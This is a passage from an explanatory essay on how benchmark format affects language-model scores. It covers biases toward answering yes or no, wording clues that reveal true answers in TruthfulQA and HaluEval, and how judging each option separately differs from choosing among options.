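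1. **The direction of the question.** The model is asked both whether it approves and whether it opposes. A model with a settled view should swap its answer. If it doesn't, something other than its view of the dilemma is affecting the reply.
2. **The printed order.** Half the prompts list "yes" first and half list "no" first. This separates a preference for a word from a preference for a position.
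3. **The labels.** The model replies with a neutral label instead of "yes" or "no", and the labels swap meanings between prompts. If it still favours whichever label means yes, then it is drawn to the affirmative verdict, since the word, label and position can't explain the choice.

A model's overall bias is the share of its replies that favour a course of action when doing so requires a "yes", minus the share when it requires a "no". It ranges from −1 for a model that always says no to +1 for one that always says yes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without reasoning. Almost all of this bias came from the answer word and its position, so changing the format would remove most of it.

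GPT-5.6-Luna had an overall bias of only −0.08, so a test that just reversed the question would have detected almost no bias. But with neutral labels, it had a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. The overall bias is a sum of separate biases, which can cancel. In Gemini 3 Flash, for example, a bias towards the word "no" offset one towards the first option.

More reasoning usually reduced the larger biases. Sonnet 4.5's overall bias moved 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost removed the preference for a position but left the preference for a word. Luna's overall bias hardly changed, but its preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Asking for reasoning doesn't guarantee it, as Sonnet 5 produced none on 99.1% of calls at the low-effort setting.

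Huang also let the models say in their own words what they would do, and had models from two families record each decision. Both recorders found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never recorded opposite decisions for the same reply. The results had a median correlation of 0.87 with a separate measure that asked for graded ratings. So the models could state a consistent view when they didn't have to answer yes or no. The free answers were also easy for a machine to classify, though each dilemma had only two courses of action.

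### Bias on factual questions

Huang's figures come from moral dilemmas, which have no answer key, so they can't show how many marks a model would lose to this bias on a factual benchmark. The format mattered most when a model was close to evenly split on a dilemma, and hardly at all when it strongly favoured one answer. This suggests that a factual benchmark should show little bias on questions that are easy for the model and more on those that are hard.

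Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found this pattern on questions with known answers. They tested GPT-4o and three small models on seven datasets, including four sets of short-answer questions, such as TriviaQA, which they converted to yes/no form. The study had three steps:

1. They asked each model the questions with the option of saying it didn't know, and sorted the questions into those it got right, those it got wrong and those it couldn't answer.
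2. They put every question in two formats, a yes/no question and a choice between two options with the same meanings as yes and no.
3. In each format, they subtracted the accuracy on questions whose answer was yes from the accuracy on those whose answer was no. Half the difference between the two results is their measure of negative bias.

A model might reject a claim for good reasons, so its answers need to be compared across formats. If it rejects the claim only when this means saying "no", the format is causing the rejection. The bias toward "no" was strongest on questions that the models couldn't answer, where the measure of bias was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Song and colleagues conclude that models use "no" as a shortcut when they lack the knowledge. GPT-4o was more biased than Mistral-7B, so small model size alone doesn't explain the bias.

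A correct "no" is weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct "yes", because models often answer "no" when they don't recognize the subject. If a benchmark asks whether a certain town is the capital of a little-known region, and it isn't, a model that has never heard of the region will often be marked correct.

Asking these models to reason step by step increased the bias in most cases, unlike in Huang's study. The models were older and hadn't been trained to reason at length, which may explain the difference. Adding lettered options, "(A) Yes" and "(B) No", usually reduced the bias for every model except Mistral.

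### Balanced keys and reversed questions

The simplest remedy is to have equal numbers of questions whose correct answers are "yes" and "no". Builders of image benchmarks adopted versions of this early, when the problem was too many "yes" answers. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Bench+*, noticed that some models especially tended to answer "yes", so they made "no" the correct answer to about 40% of their yes/no questions. A model that always answered "yes" would still have scored about 60% on those questions.

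Using an answer key with equal numbers of yes and no answers, or scoring by balanced accuracy, removes that advantage. Neither recovers the marks that a model loses through bias, as the example with *d′* = 2 shows. Reporting *d′* and *c* alongside accuracy shows whether a low score comes from a lack of ability or from a preference for one answer, and it requires no new questions.

Asking each question in reverse can reveal what kind of preference a model has. When Wu and Latecki changed "same" to "different" in their questions about photographs, the models contradicted themselves on 31.4% of the questions. But Luna's results show that reversing a question can fail to reveal a bias, so a full check also needs neutral labels.

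The reversed question also has to be unambiguous. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that" with "Is it not correct that", and the equivalent pair with "invalid". The versions with "not" can sound like a request for agreement. Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% on the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 17.5% on those with "not", although the official answers were the same. Anyone who used the "not" versions in a benchmark would mistake a difference in how models read the question for a bias toward answering yes or no.

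Letting a model decline to answer reduces unfounded noes, but it also removes correct ones. Song and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B this option. On questions it couldn't answer, when the correct answer was yes, the model withdrew 94% of its noes and 30% of its yeses. On questions it could answer, it withdrew 60% of its correct noes.

Telling a model how often the answer is yes doesn't work reliably either. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether texts were written by people or by AI, and told them the proportion of each. Models not yet trained as assistants adjusted their answers too little for the stated proportion, and most models trained as assistants adjusted them too much.

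### Adjusting the probabilities

If the evaluator can see the probabilities of "yes" and "no", a program can correct the model's preference for one of them after the model has answered. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) calculate the average log-probability of each word over a small set of questions with equal numbers of yes and no answers. They then subtract these averages from the words' log-probabilities on every other question and record whichever word now has the higher value.

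Suppose the average scores are −1.4 for "yes" and −0.4 for "no", and a question gets −0.9 for "yes" and −0.7 for "no". The uncorrected answer is no. Subtracting the averages gives 0.5 for "yes" and −0.3 for "no", so the corrected answer is yes. The model still scored "no" higher on this question, but by a smaller margin than usual.

They tested 12 models and found that 100 questions were generally enough to set the correction. These are the results for two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one before and one after training to follow instructions:

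| Yes/no questions | Original model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% → 86.6% | 78.8% → 84.6% |
| bAbI (reading puzzles) | 59.0% → 87.9% | 86.6% → 88.7% |
| COMPS (properties of things) | 79.0% → 87.0% | 86.3% → 86.3% |
| EWoK (everyday knowledge) | 65.9% → 72.5% | 75.0% → 75.5% |

On bAbI, the original model gave the same answer to 91% of the questions, so its score reflected little of its ability. The instruction-trained model gained only about two points on average across the four sets. These gains roughly measure how much bias lowers scores on factual questions. They suggest that the effect can be very large for a model without instruction training but is often modest for one that people would use.

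The correction has to be recalculated for each model, prompt and dataset. When Bhatt and Ivanova reused a correction calculated for a different model or prompt, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about one case in ten. When they reused one from a different dataset, it did so in about one case in five.

This kind of correction moves the threshold without giving the model any new evidence, so it can't help if the evidence favors the wrong answer. Laubrock found that some models often rated human texts as more likely to be AI-written than texts an AI had produced, and no threshold could make those judgments accurate.

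### Describing before deciding

Wu and Latecki avoid the biased decision instead of correcting it. For a question about whether a frisbee and a dress are the same colour, their method works as follows:

1. The model looks at the photograph and gives the colour of the frisbee, without seeing the original question.
2. In a separate conversation, it gives the colour of the dress.
3. A rule compares the two descriptions. The model itself can also do this, from the text alone.
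4. A program averages the result with the model's direct answer. If a description is missing, the direct answer stands.

On 957 questions from the GQA benchmark, this raised the average accuracy of eight models from 72.4% to 83.2%. Balanced accuracy rose by 11.6 points, so the models weren't just giving the more common answer more often. They still did better on pairs that differed, but their biases were now all in the same direction and similar in size.

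The models had usually identified the objects' properties correctly, even when they answered wrong. When they got a colour or material question wrong, their separate descriptions of the objects gave the right answer 66.3% of the time. Cropping and enlarging the two objects raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. Adding the descriptions to the prompt helped, but less than half as much if the prompt still included the photograph, because the models often kept their first answer when the descriptions contradicted it.

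Adjusting the probabilities without using the answer key did not improve these models' accuracy. Using the correct answers to fit a separate threshold for each type of question raised accuracy to 83.0%, almost the same as with the new method. This supports the view that the errors came mostly from the models' preferences for answering yes or no. But an evaluator who tuned the thresholds on the test questions would be giving the models part of the answer key.

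The method suits questions that break into separate facts. It was tested on models with no more than 9 billion parameters, so it may help larger ones less. It also changes what the benchmark measures, because the score now reflects a procedure with several steps. The first steps ask for free answers, such as "white", which a program then has to compare. That is manageable for colours, but it brings back the problem of recognising equivalent answers, which yes/no questions were meant to avoid.

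## Clues in the wording of true and false answers

A model can also get a converted question right because of how the proposed answer is worded. A surface clue is a feature of wording, such as length or negation, that a model can use to tell true answers from false ones without knowing the subject. If a benchmark's true answers tend to be longer, a model that outputs yes for long answers and no for short ones will beat chance.

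A model that follows a reliable wording clue accepts most true answers and rejects most false ones, so it scores well even under balanced accuracy and paired scoring, which reveal a preference for "yes" or "no". Researchers look for such clues by showing a program only the answers, without the question. If the program can still pick out the true ones, the answers themselves contain clues.

### Why fewer options don't help

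In the current version of TruthfulQA, the benchmark about common misconceptions, 25% of true answers open with a negation such as "No" or "Nothing", compared with 6% of false ones (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026, *Judging by the Cover*). A program could use this clue to choose the true answer from a pair with one true and one false answer. If only one answer opens with a negation, the program picks that one, and otherwise it guesses at random. It would be right 59.5% of the time, which is 50% plus half the 19-point difference between the two rates.

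With four options, the same rule gets about 38%, assuming that each wrong option has a 6% chance of opening with a negation. Chance is 25% with four options and 50% with two. After the usual correction for guessing, the rule scores 18% with four options and 19% with two, so removing options leaves this clue about as useful as before.

The clue also works on one answer at a time. A program that calls an answer true only if it opens with a negation is right about 25% of the true answers and 94% of the false ones, which again averages 59.5%. If half the answers are true, the best possible accuracy without the question is (1 + *D*)/2, where *D* is the total variation distance. This is half the sum, over all possible answers, of the absolute difference between an answer's frequency among the true ones and its frequency among the false ones. Nobody can calculate *D* for real text, so any particular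 program's accuracy is only a lower bound on the best possible accuracy, as Chandak and colleagues point out.

### TruthfulQA's original options

TruthfulQA, released in 2021, has 817 questions that models were meant to answer in their own words. Each question came with several right and wrong reference answers to help graders. Many of these answers paraphrased one another, because a grader has to recognise the same claim in different words.

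The benchmark also has a multiple-choice version made from these references, with one correct answer and usually four or five wrong ones. The original scoring program calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer and recorded the most probable one, so the options never appeared together in a prompt. Other researchers later began to print all the options in the prompt, which made the paraphrases a clue.

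Because only one option can be correct, a careful reader can rule out some options without knowing the subject. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and two of its four options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing, so both must be wrong. Another question asks whether water can be turned into wine. If the option saying that Jesus did this were true, the option saying that it can be done would also be true, so the option about Jesus must be wrong.

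In January 2025, two researchers working on a Google DeepMind project showed how far such reasoning could go. They examined 256 of the questions and estimated the accuracy of several rules that never use the question:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess at random | 22.4% |
| Rule out answers that imply another answer, then guess | 57.1% |
| Always choose the odd one out | 73% |
| Use whichever of the two tricks leaves fewer options, then guess | 79.6% |

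The last figure is theoretical, and a labelling error may have made it slightly too high. The researchers also built a working version, a small decision tree that used Gemini 1.5 Pro to identify which options implied others and which were the odd ones out. It scored 66.6% without the question, while GPT-4, at its release, had scored 60% with the question. Both tricks failed on only 37 of the 256 questions.

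### The two-option version

The TruthfulQA team responded to a draft of this criticism with a new version that shows the model one correct and one incorrect answer and asks which is correct. The team chose each incorrect answer by hand to express the relevant misconception, and kept it similar to the correct answer in length and format where they could. Unlike a yes/no question, this format still lets the model compare the answers.

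With only one wrong answer, a model can't find the true answer by ruling out paraphrases or picking the odd one out. The team also used the new version to check whether models had exploited the old one. If the extra options had helped, capable models should have scored higher on the old version. Instead, nearly all models scored higher on the new one, and scores on the two versions were closely correlated. The team concluded that models had not significantly exploited the flaw and that past results were probably valid, but recommended the new version in case future models exploit it.

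This comparison rules out heavy use of the tricks but not moderate use, because guesses are right much more often with two options. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers. It should score 80% on the new two-option version and, at 22.4% chance, 69% on the old one. If clues doubled the accuracy of its guesses on the old version to about 45%, it would score 78% there, still below 80%. If it chose the odd one out whenever it didn't know the answer, it would score 89% on the old version, and the comparison would have revealed this.

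### A classifier that never saw the question

In July 2025, Chandak and colleagues showed that the options in the new two-option version of TruthfulQA still often reveal the correct answer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. Where a benchmark had no separate training questions, they trained on a random half of the test and measured accuracy on the other half. Qwen3-4B scored 83% on this version of TruthfulQA, and DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model, did about as well.

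They found the same problem in other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| *SuperGPQA* (graduate level) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro has more options than MMLU, but a language model wrote many of the new distractors, and the classifier beat chance by a wider margin than on MMLU. In one chemistry question, nine options are numbers followed by the unit J/K, and the correct answer is 0 with no unit. In a biology question, the correct option is much longer than the rest.

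Many TruthfulQA answers make sense without their questions, so the 83% doesn't come only from surface clues. For example, a model can pick the true answer from "The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system" and "You grow watermelons in your stomach" without seeing the question. To do so, it uses knowledge of the world, which the benchmark is supposed to test.

### Six features of wording

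Namjoo and colleagues separated wording from knowledge by using a classifier with no world knowledge. It receives six numbers for each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges with words like "may" or "usually", its word count, its average word length, and how varied its words are. A logistic regression then uses a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate whether the answer is true.

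The two-option TruthfulQA has 790 pairs, or 1,580 answers. The researchers trained the classifier on four fifths of the answers at a time and tested it on the rest, always keeping the two answers to a question together. It was right 68.9% of the time. Negation mattered most, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negations. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

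Some wording clues are unavoidable in a benchmark about misconceptions. The truthful answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens, so giving that answer doesn't mean a model is exploiting the wording. But a model that has learned only to prefer negative answers would get the same credit.

To compare benchmarks, Namjoo and colleagues use the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the wording gives nothing away. These are some of the results for the 14 benchmarks they examined:

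| Benchmark | Text the classifier rated | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Correct and invented answers to questions | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Correct and invented answers about medical research | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | True and false answers | 0.715 |
| FEVER | Claims that evidence supports or refutes | 0.578 |
| VitaminC | Claims that evidence supports or refutes | 0.550 |
| *BoolQ* | Yes/no questions, without their passages | 0.525 |
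| PIQA | Right and wrong solutions to practical problems | 0.509 |

Strong clues in the wording can be avoided. PIQA's solutions are nearly identical, so they can differ little in style, and BoolQ's questions occur naturally, so nobody had to invent false answers for them.

### HaluEval and the length of answers

HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise a hallucination, meaning a claim that sounds plausible but is made up. The model sees background knowledge, a question and one candidate answer, and judges whether the answer is a hallucination. Conversion produces the same kind of yes/no question about a single answer.

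In the question-answering part, the invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. A rule that calls every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination is right 93.3% of the time. Length rules are also right 82.6% of the time on the dialogue part and 67.4% on the summary part. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the length and word-variety features, the AUC for question answering fell from 0.973 to 0.544.

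Such a clue can carry over to other benchmarks that reuse the same examples. Of the 14,900 examples in HaluBench, a later test of hallucination detection, 10,000 come from HaluEval with their original labels. The six-feature classifier does almost as well on those 10,000.

Length can also be informative outside benchmarks. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple rules based on length rivalled more elaborate methods of detecting errors in two small models' free answers. If those models tend to write more when they are wrong, that is a real property of the models. But a nine-word difference in length between a benchmark's true and false answers lets a program score well without checking any facts.

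### Removing the pairs that give the most away

Namjoo and colleagues also wrote a program, Audit-Prune, that deletes pairs until wording no longer separates true answers from false ones. For TruthfulQA it works as follows:

1. For each pair *i* and each feature *f*, it subtracts the false answer's value from the true answer's value and divides by the feature's standard deviation. The result is *d*ᵢ,*f*.
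2. It calculates the average difference for each feature across all the pairs. For negation this is positive, because true answers contain more negations.
3. It fits the logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, β*f*.
4. It scores each pair by adding up |β*f*| × |*d*ᵢ,*f*| over the features for which the pair differs in the same direction as the average.
5. It deletes the pair with the highest score and repeats the calculation on the remaining pairs, until the AUC is 0.53 or lower.
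6. It goes back through the deleted pairs and restores any that can return without pushing the AUC above 0.53.

A pair gets a high score if its true answer opens with "Nothing" and its false answer has no negation. If the false answer contains the negation, the negation adds nothing to the score, and the pair is useful because it makes negation a less reliable sign of a true answer. Recalculating the scores after each deletion also matters, because when the researchers deleted pairs in a fixed order based on their initial scores, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

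The program kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had deleted and then restored. On these, the six-feature classifier was right only 52.2% of the time. Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 models by their accuracy on the full set and on the smaller one. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 would mean an identical order. Random subsets of 476 pairs had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full ranking, and 8% of them scored below 0.915. So removing the clue changed the ranking slightly more than removing pairs at random usually does, but the difference could be due to chance. The models were small and mostly old, ranging from distilgpt2 to Qwen2.5-14B.

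The cleaned benchmark has a different mix of topics from the original. It keeps only 6 of the 22 pairs on superstitions and 1 of the 10 on politics, but all 11 on questions that depend on the speaker's location. This leaves few questions for testing whether models repeat superstitions.

Cleaning a benchmark also removes only the clues that someone thought to measure. GoldenSwag is a corrected version of HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most likely ending to a description. Models that were prompted with the options, but not trained on them, did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on the options, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. The corrections had made right and wrong endings easier for a trained classifier to tell apart.

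### Whether models use the clues

A language model that can read the question doesn't necessarily rely on the clues a trained classifier can find. In the clearest example, the question-answering part of HaluEval, GPT-3.5 scored 62.6% while the length rule gets 93.3%, so GPT-3.5 can't have been making much use of length.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave models the options without the question or any special training, and in 11 of 12 cases they did significantly better than a program that always gives the most common answer. A model may manage this by working out what the question was. If the options are three things that don't decay and a soda can, the question is probably about recycling.

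In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read the reasoning that models wrote while choosing an answer without seeing the question. GPT-5 got 55.7% of school science questions right this way. When models tried to guess the hidden science question, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one. Shallow tricks, such as picking the "messiest" number, were associated with wrong answers. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its choice, though this reasoning passed several consistency checks.

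Some successes depended on a shallow clue. One question asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. When shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

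*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into an automatic check. Three leading models of 2025 see only the answer options for each question. They vote on the correct answer and guess what the question was. The check counts a question as having a shortcut only if the vote is right and the guessed question is wrong. On the original multiple-choice TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of the questions correctly from the options alone, but only 6% counted as having a shortcut. Across 12 benchmarks, removing such questions did not change the ranking of ten models.

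The 6% may be too low. The same study found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions on the web, so a model that seems to guess the hidden question may be remembering it. Memorization is a separate problem from clues in the wording, but it also lets a model score well without the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

### Tests that would show use

Researchers can test whether a model relies on clues in the options, even when it can see the question, by keeping the options fixed and changing the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built such a test from six sets of science and common-sense questions. They paired questions where the correct answer to each was also a distractor for the other, allowing for small differences such as "rain" and "rainfall". They then gave both questions in a pair the same two options, which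 were the two correct answers. A model that ignores the question will choose the same option both times and get exactly one right.

Twelve models ranked almost the same on the test's 820 questions as on the original questions, with about 95% of pairs of models in the same order. So none of them can have ranked high mainly by using clues. But if all the models relied on clues to a similar degree, their scores would all be too high and their ranking would stay the same. The comparison also included only models from 2024 or earlier.

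Another test uses the same kind of question but reverses the clues in the wording. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 pairs about misconceptions in which the false answer is longer and contains negation and hedging, while the true answer is a short, plain statement. They tested nine classifiers trained on TruthfulQA to identify true answers from language models' internal representations. One based on Llama-3.2-3B got 26.7% right, far below the 50% expected by chance, so it had learned to rely on the wording. After training on the 476 cleaned pairs, it got 45.0%. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly on the reversed pairs, and none changed significantly on 131 ordinary factual questions.

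This is direct evidence that classifiers trained on the benchmark's answers use these clues, but it doesn't show that a model does the same when someone simply asks it a question. The reversed answers can also be awkward. One false answer about Napoleon's height begins "Nobody towered over Napoleon more than his own guards", and a model could fail on it because the sentence is confusing.

### Clues that survive in yes/no questions

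Per-option conversion removes every clue that depends on comparing options, but clues within a single answer remain.

| Clue | Options shown together | One answer shown alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two options mean the same, so both are wrong | Works | Disappears |
| One option is the odd one out | Works | Disappears |
| One option is longer than the others | Works | Works only if the model knows what length is typical |
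| The answer opens with a negation or hedges | Works | Works |

Namjoo and colleagues' results suggest that a classifier loses little accuracy when it rates answers separately instead of comparing them. Their classifier rated each answer alone and was right 68.9% of the time. Its AUC of 0.715 means that, given a random true answer and a random false one, it would pick the true one 71.5% of the time.

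To use these clues, a model needs some way to learn which style goes with true answers. A model shown two options can pick the longer one without any information about the benchmark, but a model shown a single answer of 30 characters can use its length only if it has learned that this is long for a true answer in HaluEval. It could learn this from worked examples in the prompt or from training on similar data, so the risk is greater with such examples or training than without them.

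Balepur and Rudinger's remedy for two-option questions, which is to pair questions so that each option is right once and wrong once, also suits yes/no questions. The science question about heat, light and sound has the answer "energy" and the distractor "matter". A second question could ask what solids, liquids and gases are all forms of, with the answer "matter" and the distractor "energy". Converting both gives four yes/no questions. A model that judges only the word will give the same verdict each time the word appears, so it will get exactly two of the four right. This works for short answers that fit several questions, but not for an answer like the one about watermelon seeds, which is a complete claim and is true whatever the question.

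## Judging each option separately and choosing among options

Per-option conversion removes the clues that come from comparing options, but it also removes the need to compare them. This matters for the fourth premise of the case for conversion, that the converted question tests the same ability as the original. Three abilities are relevant: producing an answer from the question alone, choosing the best answer from a list, and judging whether one proposed answer is right without seeing any others.

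### A ranking and a threshold

Suppose a model judges each option of the science question about heat, light and sound separately. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for "energy", 0.6 for "fuel", 0.2 for "electricity" and 0.1 for "matter".

To choose correctly, the model only has to rank energy first, but to judge every option correctly, it also needs a threshold between the scores of energy and the highest-scoring wrong option. With the usual threshold of one half, it answers yes to both energy and fuel, even though it would choose energy from the list.

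A threshold of 0.7 would fix the energy question, but the same threshold has to apply to every question. Suppose the model is less sure what solids, liquids and gases are all forms of, and gives "matter" 0.45 and every other option less than 0.3. It again ranks the right answer first, but a threshold of 0.7 would make it reject that answer. Any threshold low enough to accept "matter" is too low for the energy question.

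Converting a multiple-choice question into yes/no questions can make it harder, even though the chance level rises from 25% to 50%. The higher chance level helps a model that guesses, but not one that consistently judges a wrong option correct. Suppose a model always ranks the right option first but also answers yes to one wrong option. It scores 100% in multiple choice and 75% on the four converted questions. All-options scoring, which requires all four answers to be correct, gives it zero. If the benchmark keeps only the right option and that wrong one, the model scores 50%, which is the chance level.

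### Right choices and wrong judgments

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, looked for this pattern in seven models from 2024 or earlier. (MCQA is multiple-choice question answering.) They proceeded as follows:

1. They took questions that test knowledge, not calculation, from MMLU and from MedMCQA, a set of medical questions.
2. For each model, they kept only the questions that it answered correctly under every ordering of the options.
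3. They turned each option into a separate question, such as "Is it true that the sun rises from the west?"
4. In another test, they kept the multiple-choice format but replaced the right option with "None of the above".

The table gives the results for MMLU when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Right options accepted | Wrong options rejected | "None of the above" chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
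| Llama 2 13B | 70.3% | 52.5% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.3% | 43.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.2% | 41.7% | 22.6% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 90.7% | 58.8% | 24.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.6% | 68.5% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6% | 65.9% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 73.0% | 60.3% |

Llama 3 70B called more than half of the wrong options true on questions it never got wrong in multiple choice. Showing the models one right and one wrong example made little difference, and GPT-4o's rejection rate fell slightly, to 70.2%. The table can't be used to rank the models, because each was tested on its own set of questions, and a stronger model's set probably contains harder ones.

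Wang and colleagues suggest that models choose the "least incorrect" option while treating others as partly correct. They attribute this to training that teaches a model to prefer the best continuation without teaching it that the others are wrong. A bias towards answering yes could also explain why all seven models were better at accepting right options than at rejecting wrong ones.

The formulas for sensitivity (*d′*) and criterion can be used to estimate roughly how much the lean toward yes explains. Llama 3 70B has a *d′* of 1.7 and a criterion of −1.1, and GPT-4o has a *d′* of 2.3 and a criterion of −0.5. With the same sensitivity and no lean, Llama 3 70B would judge about 80% of both right and wrong options correctly, and GPT-4o about 87%. The lean therefore accounts for much of the models' difficulty with wrong options, but without it they would still misjudge between an eighth and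 a fifth of the options on questions they had always answered correctly.

The "none of the above" test doesn't depend on the word "yes", and most of the models did badly on it too. They may have been reluctant to pick that option, as Kadavath and colleagues had found with Anthropic's models. In a variant without that option, the researchers replaced the right answer with a meaningless string and told the models they could reply "no answer". GPT-4o gave that reply on about 60% of the questions, almost the same share as in the original test, so the wording of the "none of the above" option probably wasn't the main problem.

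Their analysis of confidence is weaker evidence. For four open models, they compared the average probability of "yes" for right options that a model accepted with the average for the wrong options that it accepted most confidently. The average for wrong options was 84% to 99% of the average for right ones. But the two were likely to be similar because the comparison included only options the model had already accepted. The result suggests that the models were about as confident when wrong as when right, but it doesn't measure how often they were wrong. The printed formula for wrong options also uses the probability of "no", which doesn't match the description in the text.

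Wang and colleagues ran two further tests on questions that the models had answered wrongly. In the first, they asked the models to select every correct option, and the selections included the right answer 79% to 94% of the time. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how many options the models selected, because a model that selects every option will always include the right one. In the second, they replaced the wrong option that a model had chosen with a meaningless string, and the model switched to the right answer in 31% to 58% of cases. Guessing among the three remaining options would be right about 33% of the time.

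### Tests on newer models

Later studies compare choosing with judging on the same material, but don't restrict it to questions that a model always answers correctly. On the select-all questions in *SATA-BENCH*, three models selected exactly the right set of options 33.0% of the time on average, and 30.5% when they judged each option separately. *SATA-BENCH* also splits each question into several single-answer questions, each offering one correct option and all the wrong ones. The models answered every part correctly for 45.5% of the original questions. So they could often pick out each correct option from among the wrong ones on questions where they couldn't identify the exact set of correct options.

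Several studies from autumn 2026 test decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tests three of these models on lists of options with two or more correct answers. The models had to select the software tools a request needs, the passages that support an answer, or the articles of a human-rights convention that a state had violated. The study then asked a yes/no question about each option. In both formats, a program selected every option whose probability reached a threshold, and the study used the answer key to find the threshold that worked best. The table shows how often the selected options were exactly the correct ones, first for the list and then for the yes/no questions.

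| Model | Tools | Passages | Human-rights cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | 57% → 31% | 62% → 29% | 52% → 44% |
| Liquid d1 | 46% → 38% | 64% → 27% | 48% → 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 34% → 24% | 49% → 27% | 54% → 38% |

Judging options separately did worse in eight of the nine cases. A uniform lean towards yes can't explain this, because the best threshold already allows for it. In 42% to 76% of the examples, the yes/no probabilities ranked every right option above every wrong one. In those examples, the best threshold still selected exactly the right options only 49% to 71% of the time. The rest failed because, as with the two science questions above, no single threshold suited every question.

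Some of the difficulty comes from the questions. One asks whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, and the two correct passages give one birth date each. Neither passage answers the question alone, so it's unclear whether a model should say that Sharapova's "supports the answer". GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave a probability of 0.00 that it does. When Munot asked instead whether the passage had information that answered part of the question, the probability rose to 0.96, but the probability for the most tempting irrelevant passage also rose, from 0.01 to 0.50.

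The same models correctly chose "none of the above" much more often when the other options were plainly wrong. They chose it 93% to 100% of the time when the other options were drawn at random from other examples, but only 7% to 37% of the time when those options were human-rights articles that a state hadn't violated in the case at hand. This suggests that the models can reject a whole list, but often choose a wrong option when it is plausible.

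Judging options separately can also make the ranking worse. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had Jev sort messages by purpose and news articles by topic. They compared its ordinary choice, made with all the options in view, with the option that got the highest probability of yes when Jev judged each separately. The separate judgments picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. With 128 options, they were right 69.3% of the time, against 84.9% for the ordinary choice. Picking the highest probability doesn't require a threshold, so seeing the alternatives together must have helped Jev choose.

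Separate judgments don't depend on which other options are on the list. When Rajput and colleagues added one option to a two-option list, the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival typically changed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, even if the new option had little to do with the text. With separate yes/no questions, the corresponding ratio changed by no more than about 2%. A benchmark builder who wants to know how a model judges "energy" regardless of the distractors therefore has a reason to prefer separate questions.

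But a model that sees one option at a time can't tell how many of the others are right. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) asked separate yes/no questions about many possible labels for each text, such as 28 emotions. Yes was correct for only 4% of the labels, but Jev's average probability of yes was 21%. On single yes/no questions where yes was correct 52% of the time, its average was slightly low, at 47%. Jev's probabilities therefore don't fall far enough when correct options are rare, but it has no fixed lean towards yes. Converting a four-option question into one yes/no question per option makes "no" the correct answer to three quarters of them, so some of the wrong acceptances that Wang and colleagues found may have the same cause.

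A better threshold can recover much of this loss when the ranking is good. Deußer and colleagues set a separate threshold for each label using 1,000 training examples. On a test of spotting unfair clauses in terms of service, this raised Jev's F1 from 0.50 to 0.75. The F1 of Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model tested with its reasoning switched off, rose from 0.58 to 0.76. A yes/no benchmark that accepts the models' written answers does not make this adjustment.

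A model can also give contradictory answers in the two formats. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev*, gave three small JevK5 models a text and a question that the text might not answer. The models chose between possible answers and "unable to answer" in one format, and answered yes or no to whether the question could be answered in the other. The two decisions conflicted in 37% of cases for the 2-billion-parameter model, 27% for the 4-billion and 17% for the 9-billion. In most of its conflicts, the 4-billion model classified the question as unanswerable but still chose an answer to it.

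### The same questions given to students

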